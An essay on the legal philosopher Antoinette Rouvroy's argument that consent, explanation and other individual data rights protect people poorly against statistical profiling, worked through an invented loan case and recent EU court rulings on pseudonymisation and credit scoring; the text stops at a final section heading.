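# Antoinette Rouvroy on the limits of consent, transparency and individual data rights

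## Rouvroy and government through statistical profiles

Antoinette Rouvroy is a Belgian legal philosopher who studies how law is affected when public bodies and companies govern people through statistical prediction. According to a Council of Europe biographical note, she received her doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence in 2006, has held a research post at the University of Namur since 2008 and has served as an expert on the foresight committee of the French data protection authority. Her earlier work, including a 2007 book, dealt with predictive genetics, which raises a related problem when an insurer or employer learns something about a healthy person's likely future and acts on it now.

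European data protection law relies heavily on each person's powers to consent to the processing of her own data, inspect it, object to it or ask for an explanation. Rouvroy argues that these powers give people little protection when an organisation governs them through profiles. A profile is a statistical pattern drawn from many people's data and applied to anyone who shows the same traits, so most of the data behind it concern other people.

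Rouvroy developed the argument over about six years. She and the philosopher Thomas Berns gave an early statement of it in *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (2010). They returned to the subject in a longer article, *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), available in English as *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*. Her own chapter *The end(s) of critique* (2013) contrasts the new statistical practices with the courtroom and the legislature. The most practical of the texts is her report *Of Data and Men* (11 January 2016). She wrote it for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, which was then revising Convention 108, its 1981 data protection treaty.

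### From traces to predictions

Rouvroy and Berns divide the making and use of profiles into three stages: mass data collection, data mining, and the use of the results to anticipate behaviour. They separate the stages only to explain them. In practice the stages merge, and each supplies material for the others.

The first step is collecting data. Governments collect it for security and to manage spending, companies to sell more, and scientists to learn, while individuals publish a good deal about themselves unasked. The data is stored by default, and whoever records a purchase or a journey often does not know what other data the record will later be combined with, or for what purpose. Out of context, the record reveals almost nothing, and Rouvroy and Berns think this is why people give up such traces so easily. It also weakens any consent they could be said to have given.

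Data mining is the automated search for correlations in these stores. Traditional statisticians start with a hypothesis and collect data to test it, whereas data mining derives hypotheses from the data. Rouvroy and Berns do not object to correlations as such, but they ask that people who use them distinguish correlation from cause, watch for self-fulfilling predictions, and refuse to settle political matters, such as how far a society should share risks, on correlations alone.

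In the last stage, an organisation matches a person to a profile and acts on what the profile predicts. Rouvroy and Berns mention credit, surgery, insurance premiums and shopping recommendations, and describe one example in detail. A traveller looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa that leaves in three days and sees a price of €180. She compares other sites, and when she returns half an hour later the price has risen by €50. The airline's system has classified her as a "captive traveller" based on her searches and departure date, and the sudden rise hurries her into buying. From another computer with a different internet address, she would still pay €180. Rouvroy and Berns name no airline and give no measurements, so the example illustrates the mechanism they have in mind but does not establish that airlines used it.

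### Categories that people share and clusters that nobody sees

Sorting people into groups is an old practice, but Rouvroy argues that the groups now come from a different source. The French statistician Alain Desrosières, on whom she and Berns draw heavily, described official statistics as the product of conventions. For example, someone has to decide who counts as unemployed before anyone can count the unemployed. Because people make these conventions, other people can dispute them.

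In the 2016 report Rouvroy builds on this by distinguishing categorisation from clustering. Categorisation starts from groups that already exist, such as an age bracket, a religious community or the parents at a school, and looks for the features that place a person in one of them. Members can usually recognise themselves, may feel some loyalty to each other, and can organise. European Union anti-discrimination law presupposes such groups, since it lists the characteristics it protects: sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Clustering starts from the data and produces groups that had no name or social existence before the software found them, so their members do not know that they belong. Rouvroy and Berns had already argued in 2010 that when a classification matches no group that people recognise, collective action against it becomes unthinkable,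 whatever discrimination it may cause.

The contrast is less clear in most applications than in theory. Rouvroy's report describes supervised learning, in which people give the system past cases with the right answers, such as medical measurements with the diagnoses that followed. A lender that predicts default works this way. Someone chose default as the target beforehand and decided how many missed payments count as default. Only the grouping of borrowers who tend to default comes out of the data. Rouvroy and Berns allow for this, since they deny that such systems arise without human intention. Her contrast therefore applies to the grouping but not to the target, which remains a convention that people can argue about. However, a borrower the lender has turned down would need to see the grouping.

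A cluster can be biased even if it doesn't correspond to a named social group. Rouvroy gives the example of employers' records in which women, or people of a particular ethnic group, more often left the workforce early or missed promotion. If past discrimination produced those records, a profile of employability built on them will reproduce that discrimination and present it as a fact about who succeeds at work.

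### Algorithmic governmentality

Rouvroy and Berns call this arrangement algorithmic governmentality. The second word comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for the forms of reasoning and the techniques by which authorities steer conduct. In the 2013 article, Rouvroy and Berns define algorithmic governmentality as a type of rationality that rests on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of massive quantities of data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. In her chapter, Rouvroy applies "government" broadly to anyone who frames what others can do or perceive, including search engines, insurers, parents and schoolteachers. A lender governs in this sense when it decides who can borrow and at what price.

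Such government relies on a kind of knowledge that Rouvroy calls data behaviourism, a way of predicting preferences, attitudes and conduct from recorded data without regard to a person's motives or anything she might say about them. Infra-individual data are fragments of behaviour, such as a click, a purchase or the hour of a phone call, that reveal little about a person until someone combines them with other data. Supra-individual profiles are the patterns that emerge from the combined fragments of many people. The person herself falls between these two levels. She could explain her actions, but the system does not need her explanation. This is what Rouvroy means when she writes that algorithmic governmentality is "without subject".

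Rouvroy compares profiles with law. A statute forbids something and threatens a penalty. People subject to it can understand the prohibition, weigh it up and still break it. If they do, they can give their reasons to a court, which may accept them. A profile takes effect through an alert, a price or the absence of an offer. Someone who is never shown an offer has no prohibition to disobey and no occasion to explain themselves.

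Rouvroy and Berns use "without subject" in a limited sense, and they reject the idea that profiling dissolves the individual. People keep their understanding and their will, they write, but power no longer acts on them mainly through those capacities. In the chapter, Rouvroy makes a bolder suggestion, directed at part of the literature on surveillance, that profiling may make people conform *less* in advance than visible surveillance does, because they cannot adjust to a norm they cannot perceive. That seems right only while the norm stays hidden. In her 2016 report, she observes that people react to descriptions of themselves, sometimes beforehand, either to fit them or to escape them. A borrower who hears that a lender distrusts applications made at night can apply during the day. Profiling thus bypasses people to varying degrees, and most completely when they know least about the profile.

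### A loan application

Rouvroy's argument applies even when the algorithms predict well. At the start of the chapter, she sets aside whether they work and asks which tasks of perceiving, judging and deciding people hand over when they rely on the apparent success of such systems, and what they lose by doing so. An invented example can therefore assume that the lender's statistics are sound.

Suppose a lender holds the records of 100,000 past loans, of which 4,000 (4%) ended in default. Its software finds 5,000 borrowers who share three trivial traits: they applied after midnight, typed their names without capital letters and had changed their phone number within the past year. Of these borrowers, 600 (12%) defaulted. Ana applies for a loan and has all three traits. The lender treats her as a 12% risk, three times the average, and refuses her or charges her more.

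The pattern the lender found is real. At the general rate, about 200 of the 5,000 would have defaulted, give or take a few dozen. The actual 600 is too many to be chance, even if the software tried a very large number of combinations. But the other 4,400, or 88%, repaid, so the 12% default rate is true of the group but doesn't show whether Ana would repay. If the software had picked three other traits of hers, she would have been in a different group with a different rate. Rouvroy writes in the 2016 report that a profile is not really about any one person and that nobody fits it exactly, although it changes the opportunities of everyone it is applied to. Ana may have applied after midnight because she works night shifts, but the profile gives her the same figure as everyone else with her three traits, whatever their histories.

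Lenders have always generalised. A bank manager with thirty years' experience also judged applicants by the borrowers he remembered, and a lender that refused to generalise could not lend at all. Rouvroy's case therefore cannot be that generalisation is wrong. She and Berns say that profiling makes it unnecessary to take an interest in individuals as individuals. The manager had to meet Ana, could have heard about the night shifts, and would have had to defend the refusal himself. None of this shows that he would have treated her better, and Rouvroy and Berns concede that human assessments of merit and need are rarely free of prejudice.

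In the 2016 report, Rouvroy takes up the question of accuracy, which the chapter sets aside. She says the reliability of such knowledge is far from certain, because the data depend on what the sensors can record and where they are placed, and because a model can reproduce human bias and make it look like fact. She adds that acting on a prediction changes the situation, so nobody can establish afterwards what would have happened otherwise. The loan example supports this point, since a lender that refuses everyone with the three traits never learns which of them would have repaid. If it lends to them at a higher rate, the larger instalments may push some of them into default and so confirm the profile.

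But Rouvroy goes too far when she also claims that failure loses its meaning here because the system absorbs every deviation as new data and refines the model. A lender whose approved borrowers default at 8% when the model predicted 4% has lost money and knows it. What it doesn't learn is whether the people it turned away, like Ana, would have repaid.

### The rights at issue

In Ana's situation, the law gives her individual data rights, which each person exercises over the processing of her own data. If the lender relies on consent rather than another legal ground, Ana can decide whether it may process her data. She has a right to information about who is processing the data and for what purposes. The right of access lets her see what the lender holds about her, and she can have errors corrected. She can also object to processing she has not agreed to, and the lender must then stop unless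 it has good enough grounds to continue. A right to explanation should let her find out how the system arrived at its result, and a right to contest the decision lets her give her side and have somebody review it.

In the 2016 report, Rouvroy discusses several of these rights as they appeared in the draft revision of Convention 108. Article 5 of the draft required "free, specific, informed and unambiguous consent" or another legitimate basis laid down by law. Article 7bis obliged controllers (the organisations that decide why and how personal data are processed) to inform the people concerned. Article 8 gave everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into account, and a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them.

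The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted a few months after the report and applied since May 2018, contains provisions that closely resemble these. Its definition of consent is nearly the same, and its Article 22 also deals with solely automated decisions. But the texts differ, so a criticism of the draft applies to the GDPR only where the corresponding provision has the same effect. In a March 2020 interview with the Green European Journal, Rouvroy called the GDPR "too focused on the individual", but she did not analyse it article by article, as she had the draft Convention.

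## Consent and control over one's own data

In her 2016 report, Rouvroy makes two arguments against relying on consent. The first is that people seldom make a real choice when they agree to the processing of their data. Better rules on how companies ask for consent could solve this problem, at least in principle. The second is that even a person who understands everything and chooses freely is governed by a profile that comes mostly from other people's data, which no redesign of the consent form would change.

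### How people come to agree

Many companies ask for consent in a standard contract and make agreement a condition of using the device or service. Some give the device away free to anyone who agrees. Rouvroy thinks that in such cases it matters little whether the consent was informed. She asks instead whether people should be able to give up a fundamental right in exchange for a service.

Other companies store data unless the user objects, and few users do. Rouvroy takes three explanations for this from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The first is inertia, because erasing traces takes effort and each trace looks too trivial to bother with. The second is that unsure users assume that someone more expert chose the default and that most other people accept it. The third is that people mind losing an advantage more than they value gaining one, so a company can discourage them from opting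 out by listing the personalised services they would lose.

Rouvroy adds resignation to the reasons people consent. For *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed 1,506 adult American internet users by telephone. They found that 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. Rouvroy uses the study against the marketing industry's claim that people knowingly trade data for discounts. These answers do not show why anyone clicked "accept" on a given day, but they make the click poor evidence that the person was content.

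On paper, the GDPR meets much of this. Its definition of consent requires a statement or a clear affirmative act, so a company cannot treat silence as agreement. The Namur jurist Yves Poullet points out in *Consent* (2022) that the GDPR also presumes consent is not free when a company makes a contract depend on data processing the contract does not need.

Cookie banners, which ask for permission to store small tracking files on a visitor's device, show that practice is less encouraging. According to research summarised in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 86% of the leading German websites that offered a "reject" option used visual cues to steer visitors towards accepting. The paper also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users, in which 76% found the banners annoying and only 34% thought cookie settings important.

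Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran a field experiment using a browser extension that changed the cookie banners participants saw. The design varied at random for each combination of user and website, as Fradkin (2024) explained when registering the study in *Cookie Consent Dark Patterns and Website Competition*. Farronato and colleagues found that, without any manipulation, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When the banner hid some options behind extra clicks, people shifted strongly towards the options that were easier to reach. Many users dismissed the banner without choosing, and many were confused about what the default then was.

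These results support Rouvroy's account of defaults but complicate her remedy. She favours opt-in systems and proposes requiring controllers to guarantee that consent comes from personal choice, not from offered benefits or manipulated design. Farronato and colleagues estimate that, if people must decide site by site, users do best when the banner shows every option clearly and treats not answering as acceptance, which is the opposite of opt-in. Letting people decide once, in the browser, helps far more because it saves them from deciding repeatedly. In a May 2026 summary, Farronato and colleagues put the gain from this at 150% more than the gain from banning manipulative designs. However, they measure consumer surplus, which is the benefit to the users themselves. This leaves out what a company can infer about other people from those users' data, the subject of Rouvroy's other argument.

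### Our neighbours' data

For building a profile, Rouvroy writes, "our neighbours' data are as good as our own". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An organisation learns a pattern from many people's records, and no single record makes much difference to it.
2. To apply the pattern to someone, the organisation needs only a few facts about her, which may seem trivial.
3. Consent gives each person a say over her own data and none over her neighbours'.
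4. So a person who refuses to contribute her data leaves the pattern as it was, and the organisation can still apply it to her.

The loan example shows how little one refusal does. Suppose Ana had borrowed from the same lender before, had repaid, and was one of the 5,000 people in the group with the three traits. If she has that record removed and the lender recalculates, the group's default rate goes from 600 in 5,000 (12%) to 600 in 4,999 (12.002%). The rate rises slightly because she was one of the people who repaid. When she applies again after midnight, the lender still places her in that group.

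Rouvroy considers whether the law could give everyone ownership of their neighbours' data, since those data affect them too. She dismisses the idea as unmanageable, because many people could then claim to own the same information.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. The lender needs to know when Ana applied and how she typed her name. If she could stop it from using those facts, it could not match her to the group, whatever it had learned from other borrowers. Consent would then protect her when the lender applies a profile, though not when it builds one. But this would work only if Ana knew that the hour mattered and the lender treated people who withheld it no worse than anyone else. A person's own data also matter more where a company bases its predictions on a long record of that person's behaviour, as a music service may do, or where the group is very small.

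The first premise holds even if many people refuse, as long as those who refuse resemble those who don't. If 19 in 20 of the group withdrew at random, the lender would still have 250 records with about 30 defaults, compared with the 10 expected at the general rate of 4%. The lender would be less sure of the group's exact default rate, but could still see that it was well above the general rate.

The default rate changes when the people who refuse differ from those who stay. If half of the 4,400 who repaid withdrew and every defaulter stayed, the rate would rise to 600 in 2,800, or 21%. If only half the defaulters withdrew, it would fall to 300 in 4,700, or 6%. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) argue in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* that the design of a request for data affects which people share as well as how many, and that a company that only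 maximises the number may end up with a biased sample.

Selective refusal does not give Ana control, though. In the first case, she faces a worse rate because other careful borrowers valued their privacy. A large group could pressure the lender by refusing together, but the members of an unnamed cluster cannot find one another.

### Anonymous data and unidentified people

Organisations often reply that they build their models from anonymous data. Rouvroy first answers that anonymity is unreliable. She cites *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), in which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined three months of credit-card records from 1.1 million people, without names, addresses or card numbers. Four known purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. Knowing the price of a purchase raised the risk of reidentification by about a fifth on average. Singling someone out this way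 requires knowing about the four purchases, as a colleague or a shop with a loyalty scheme might.

Rouvroy concludes that anonymity depends less on how revealing each item is than on how many items an organisation holds, how varied they are and how long it keeps them. Anonymous data may also become identifiable later if someone matches them with another dataset. She considers treating anonymous data as personal whenever their use may affect someone's social or economic opportunities, but finds this hard to put into practice because nobody can easily tell when an anonymous item starts to contribute to a profile, or whom the profile will eventually concern. She thinks it more feasible to require organisations to assess the risk of re-identification, review the assessment regularly and disclose it before asking for consent. This would make consent better informed but would not address the neighbours'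 data.

Rouvroy's other answer holds even if nobody is re-identified. Suppose the lender strips the names from its old records so thoroughly that no one could restore them. The default rate for Ana's group stays the same, so the lender still charges her more. Rouvroy suggests that power now works less through identifying individuals than through impersonal categories of risk and opportunity. If so, a law that applies only to data about identifiable people will leave some of that power unregulated.

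How much it misses depends on what counts as personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, addressed that question. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so linking a comment to its author required information that was kept separately. Several of the people affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor that the Board had not told them about Deloitte.

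The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no effective means of identifying the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Board could identify those people when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the regulation that binds the EU's own institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the GDPR defines personal data identically.

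Applied to lending, the ruling leaves the kind of gap that Rouvroy's argument points to. A bank that collects loan records must tell its borrowers who will receive them. But an analytics company that receives the records in coded form, and cannot trace them to individuals, may be able to work out the three-trait profile without processing personal data. Data protection law applies again once a lender uses the profile on Ana, because the lender knows who she is. She then has rights over that use, but the analytics company may have no duties under that law to her or to the people whose records it used.

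### What the GDPR offers besides consent

A defender of the GDPR can object that Rouvroy criticizes its weakest part. Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and a lender would more likely rely on its contract with Ana or on its legitimate interests. Poullet points out that consent was a late addition to data protection law. Neither the first national laws nor the original Convention 108 of 1981 mentioned it. It became a ground for processing in European law with the EU's 1995 directive.

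The objection is correct about Rouvroy's attack on cookie-style consent. It is weaker against the argument about neighbours' data, which applies equally to other individual powers. If Ana objects to the processing of her old record, or has it erased, the rate still changes by only two thousandths of a percentage point.

The GDPR also imposes principles that bind controllers regardless of consent. Controllers must collect data for specified purposes and keep no more than those purposes require. Rouvroy and Poullet (2009) made a similar point about the 1995 directive in their chapter *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development*, observing that disproportionate processing could be unlawful even with unambiguous consent. By 2016 Rouvroy thought that large-scale data analysis ran directly counter to these principles, because an item's usefulness depends on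 how much other data it can be combined with, so companies keep more than they need. She doubts that users can check whether companies comply. But this is a complaint about enforcement, and she concludes that lawmakers should reaffirm the purpose principle and, where appropriate, extend it to anonymised data.

Impact assessments seem better suited to her concern. When processing is likely to create a high risk, the controller must examine its effects beforehand, even if nobody has complained. A lender could find out at this stage that its night-time rule penalises shift workers. But Poullet, who approves of the requirement, says in *Cinq ans après* (2023) that the assessments are rarely effective in practice, because organisations see them as an administrative burden and hand them to outside consultants.

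Representative actions let an organisation bring a case for many people, and the GDPR lets member states allow this without a mandate from each person. Rouvroy and Poullet recommended class actions in 2009 to reduce inequalities of power and information, though they expected deeper social inequalities to be harder to remedy. Rouvroy's later work suggests that such actions also depend on knowing which group is affected. An organisation can sue for shift workers once it suspects that lenders treat them badly, but it can't sue for people who type their names in lower case until somebody discovers that lenders take this into account.

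### Informational self-determination and "possessive individualism"

Rouvroy's view of data protection changed between 2009 and 2016, but not steadily in one direction. In their chapter, she and Poullet largely defend data protection. They start from a December 1983 decision in which the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law. The court recognised a right to informational self-determination, the authority of each person to decide when, and within what limits, others may learn about her private life.

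Rouvroy and Poullet argue that this right is not a kind of property. The German court denied that anyone has absolute mastery over "his" data, and it based the right on human dignity and the free development of personality. It reasoned that people may stay away from a meeting if they fear that someone is recording who attends, which harms democracy as well as them. On this view, control over data is a means to self-development and political participation, and people aren't entitled to sell it. Rouvroy and Poullet blame the property reading on "possessive individualism", the habit of treating whatever concerns a person as her private possession. They also warn that when some people trade "their" data, those who would rather disclose nothing are worse off. This warning anticipates the neighbours' data argument, but it concerns the pressure on people who refuse to disclose their data rather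 than statistical inference.

In the 2013 chapter, Rouvroy applies the same phrase to the law, writing of "the possessive individualism of data protection regimes", and calls approaches centred on the person ill-grounded and ineffective. She is equally doubtful about software that gives people more privacy or transparency, because it works inside the system it is supposed to challenge. She wants to preserve "the common", a shared space where people address one another and give accounts of themselves, as they do in a courtroom or a theatre.

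Rouvroy's 2016 report is closer to the 2009 chapter. In the report, she contrasts a market approach, which treats data as goods, with one that tries to limit the power of those who control data, and says the second clearly prevails in Europe. This is hard to reconcile with her 2013 charge. She also wavers on consent, calling free and informed consent a "purely illusory requirement" and then proposing stricter conditions for it on the same page.

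Rouvroy probably tried to improve consent because she was commissioned to comment on a draft treaty that relied partly on it. The two positions are compatible if stricter consent is only a minimum. Requiring companies to ask honestly prevents some abuses, even if Ana's answer does not change the profile. But anyone who accepts the argument about neighbours' data has to look beyond consent for the main protection.

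### Collective remedies

The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2017) appeared a year after Rouvroy's report. Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor, drafted them. Rouvroy had cited his work on the limits of consent and thanked him for his comments. The *Guidelines* advise lawmakers not to limit the idea of control to control by individuals, and they centre on assessing risks to society. Controllers should assess the social and ethical effects of their processing, including discrimination, and publish the results, except for anything that is secret by law. States should encourage the involvement of groups that may be affected. A note to the definition of personal data includes information used to single people out of a dataset and make decisions about them from group profiles. This is close to Rouvroy's concern about people whom nobody identifies.

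The guidelines rely more on consent than Rouvroy does. They suggest an interface that simulates the effects of data use, so that people can learn by trying it. It might show Ana that the same application costs less at noon. The guidelines also leave the assessment mainly to the controller, who should seek advice from the data protection authority when the effects may be significant. Rouvroy wanted closer public control of anonymised databanks built for this kind of analysis, and suggested that authorities should have to approve them. In 2021 the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on profiling, which calls for stronger safeguards when the profiling is high-risk. Like the guidelines, it stays within data protection law, while Rouvroy doubts whether a method that starts from the individual suits the problem.

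The American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen departs further from individual control in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She distinguishes a person's relation to the company that collects her data from her relations to people who share some feature with her, because data about one of them inform decisions about the others. Individual rights address the first kind of relation and largely neglect the second. Viljoen agrees with Rouvroy up to this point, but she wants democratic institutions to decide which data organisations may collect and for what purposes. She also accepts that a public purpose can justify collecting data from people who would rather refuse. Rouvroy's proposals are mostly meant to restrain data-driven systems, and she is wary of governments that rely on data even when they act in good faith. In the loan case, Viljoen's approach would let a legislature decide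 whether lenders may set prices by the hour of application, and the decision would cover every borrower, including those who had clicked "accept".

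## Transparency, explanation and reasons

Refusing consent doesn't change the lender's profile of Ana, but she could still ask how the lender arrived at 12%. Article 8 of the draft Convention would have given her the right to learn the reasoning behind the data processing. Rouvroy sees some good in this right because it would narrow the gap between what the organisation and the person know. But she calls it unrealistic and paradoxical for systems that learn from data, and insufficient even where an organisation could comply. She would replace it with a right to reasons for the decision.

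### Objections to explaining the reasoning

Rouvroy considers the right unrealistic because a system that learns from data does not start from a theory or hypothesis that anyone could state. It finds regularities through a process that people cannot readily turn into a story. She thinks this is hardest in unsupervised learning, where the software looks for patterns in largely unstructured data without being given past cases with the correct answers. She even doubts that what such software does should be called "reasoning".

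The charge of paradox comes from the American scholar David Golumbia, who points out that computers register things in ways that have no connection with human perception. On his argument, anyone who insists on seeing what is by nature invisible to people is asking for a contradiction. But Ana wants a statement, in words she understands, of what the result depended on. She can understand that without perceiving what the software registers, much as a patient can learn what a blood test found without being able to see cholesterol. If nobody can produce a true statement of that kind, her request is unrealistic, which was Rouvroy's first complaint, but not contradictory.

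The objection that explanation is not enough is harder to answer, because it applies to simple models as much as to complicated ones. A full account of the calculation would still leave out where the data came from, what instruments recorded them and how they were cleaned. Suppose the lender's server keeps Helsinki time. If Ana applies from Lisbon at 10:30 p.m., the server records her application as made after midnight. When the lender tells her that the hour of her application raised her risk, it describes its model correctly, but she has no way of knowing that the clock was two hours off.

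Rouvroy (2014) had already told the journal *Statistique et société* that she did not believe algorithms could be made transparent at all. She cited technical obstacles and legal ones, since companies can invoke trade secrets and governments can invoke national defence.

In her 2013 chapter, Rouvroy argues more generally that "transparency enhancing technologies", tools that show people how organisations process their data, are "disabled" because they operate within algorithmic governmentality. The law lets people challenge its rules in parliaments, which can amend them, and in courts, which hear objections. Profiling has no such forum, so she thinks people would have no time or place to contest it even if everything became transparent to everybody. A dashboard might show Ana her score, and she might learn to apply at noon, but she would still have nobody to hear her objections.

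That is true of the dashboard alone, but Ana could take what she learned from it to a court, a regulator or a newspaper, all outside the lender's system. So whether such a tool keeps people inside the system depends a good deal on what they can do with the information.

Rouvroy does support some disclosure. In the 2016 report she proposes that a company which adjusts its prices or offers to a customer's profile should have to say so in a clearly visible note, no later than when it makes the offer. She considers phrases such as "improving the customer experience" misleading, because the aim is to raise profits. Ana cannot contest anything until she knows that the lender profiled her. She would learn that from such a note, but not how the lender did it.

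### The logic of a decision and the reasons for it

Rouvroy's alternative depends on distinguishing logic from reasons. The logic is how a system produced its result, and the reasons are what justify the decision in the affected person's circumstances.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose group has a default rate above 10%, and it answers Ana's request fully and honestly. It lists her three traits and explains that 12% of earlier borrowers who shared them defaulted. Ana has a right to have errors corrected, but there are none here. She knows the full logic of the decision but still has no answer to what would probably be her first question, which is why somebody who works nights should go without a loan because other people who applied at that hour failed to repay.

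Even if the lender's figures are sound, its decision could still be unjust. Rouvroy makes this point most clearly in the 2014 interview, where she imagines an insurer whose data lead it to exclude victims of domestic violence from life insurance. She says the exclusion might be economically rational and actuarially justified, but would still be socially unjust. The insurer could explain its logic without justifying why people should bear the consequences of violence done to them.

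In the 2016 report, Rouvroy also argues that people who worry only about machine errors assume that there is an objective truth the system would otherwise have found, and that a just decision simply follows from it. She quotes the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who wrote that facts carry their own circumstances with them and that whoever knows the circumstances will change them. For her, then, a person should be able to challenge the circumstances behind a fact as well as the fact itself.

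She therefore proposes rewording the draft Article 8 to entitle people to know "the reasons given, in view of his or her specific circumstances", for a decision based on automated processing. The organisation could not treat the profile as a full description of those circumstances. Rouvroy expects this to let people challenge decisions and to make whoever takes a decision responsible for it. Merely letting people state their views seems too weak to her, because their word would count for little against a finding that looks objective, and because the model already contains whatever is statistically relevant about them before they speak.

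Rouvroy also argues that where somebody suspects indirect discrimination, or where a system is too opaque to check, the organisation using the system should have to prove to the supervisory authority that its decisions do not discriminate. Ana would then not have to gather evidence that she could never obtain. Rouvroy bases this proposal on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits discrimination, but she admits that it is unsettled how far the article makes states responsible for discrimination between private parties.

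A duty to give individual reasons has drawbacks that Rouvroy does not discuss. To take account of Ana's night shifts, the lender has to find out about them, perhaps by asking for payslips or a roster, so it collects more about her than the three trivial traits it started with. Somebody also has to read what she sends. A lender that handles thousands of small loans will be tempted to use a standard paragraph stating that it has considered the applicant's circumstances, and a clerk who has already seen the 12% can easily find reasons to match it.

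Another difficulty is that a group's record may be the only evidence of whether a stranger will repay, in which case the lender's honest reason is partly statistical. Rouvroy's duty would still require the lender to defend, for example, counting the hour of application against a person who works at night. The lender might be able to defend using missed payments, but would probably struggle to defend using lower-case letters.

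### Disobeying and accounting for oneself

This proposal rests on Rouvroy's view of what law has to protect in people. At the end of the 2016 report, she names two meta-rights, capacities that the rule of law presupposes because without them nobody could debate or challenge a rule. The first is the capacity to disobey, which for her includes not being where others expect us to be and not doing everything we are predicted to be capable of. The second is the capacity to account for our own actions, decisions and intentions, whatever others infer about them from a profile.

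She explains the first more fully in an October 2014 talk, which appears in Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016), *The Digital Regime of Truth*. She objects there to pre-emption, which arranges people's surroundings so that an act cannot happen. Nobody can then disobey, as they could disobey a statute, and no court hears the case. Refusing a loan has the same structure. When the lender refuses Ana because of a 12% risk, it takes away her chance to be one of the 88% who repay.

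Rouvroy follows the American philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that people become subjects by giving an account of themselves, whether or not the account is true. Rouvroy's example in the talk is the French philosopher Louis Althusser, who killed his wife in 1980 and never stood trial because doctors found him unfit. She reads his autobiography as a melancholy reflection on being deprived of a trial, where he might have recognised himself in what he had done. On this view, a hearing has value for the person even when it doesn't change the outcome, though Ana presumably cares more about getting the loan.

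Neither meta-right could go into a statute as it stands. It is hard to say whom Ana would sue for failing to respect her unpredictability, and a general right not to be predicted would make insurance impossible. The meta-rights are more useful as a test of ordinary rights. A right to explanation passes this test only if the person can respond to the explanation and someone is obliged to listen.

### What a credit agency had to explain

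Whether explanation is unrealistic depends on the model. Some lenders use a table that adds points for a steady income and subtracts points for missed payments, so applicants can follow the result with simple arithmetic. Ana's three-trait profile is even simpler. When a model is too complicated to read, developers can study it from the outside by changing one input at a time and seeing when the result changes. They can also fit a simple model that approximates the complicated one for cases close to the one in question.

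These methods also have weaknesses. The imitation may not match the original. Changing the inputs often gives several true answers, and the organisation can choose which one to give. Suppose Ana would have been in a group with a 6% default rate if she had applied by day, and in one with a 7% rate if she had used capital letters. Either change would have got her the loan, so the lender can mention only the less embarrassing one.

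In the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the explanation did not match the decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy enough. She sought an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, but the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good.

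The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in October 2019, but it provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, said it was satisfied. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court listed the minimum the agency should disclose: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

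This list is hard to reconcile with Rouvroy's claim that explanation is unrealistic, because it presupposes a formula with a value for each factor, which a competent person could follow. CK could not understand her score because the agency refused to show it. Rouvroy had mentioned this legal obstacle in 2014, but her 2016 argument that explanation is "unrealistic" leaves it out.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, and complexity does not excuse the organisation from giving an explanation. In a case like CK's, the national court could find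 it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the actual profiling differed from the result it had sent her.

The Court rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

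The ruling largely answers the charge of paradox, because CK can learn what would have changed her result without following the machine's operations. It also weakens the charge that explanation is unrealistic. Even though a court cannot make an unreadable model readable, a lender that cannot explain its model runs a legal risk by using it for such decisions.

CK is entitled to know how the agency used her data, and the GDPR also lets people ask where an organisation obtained data about them. Neither right gives her an account of the origin or cleaning of the other people's records used to build the scoring rule. The procedure for trade secrets may help a little, because a judge or regulator can examine material about third parties that no customer would be allowed to see.

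The Court writes that people must be able to understand the reasons which led to a decision before they contest it, but by "reasons" it means how the result came about, which is the decision's logic rather than its justification. The lender's honest letter to Ana would probably satisfy the judgment, though she would still have no explanation of why the refusal was fair.

### Drivers who pooled their data

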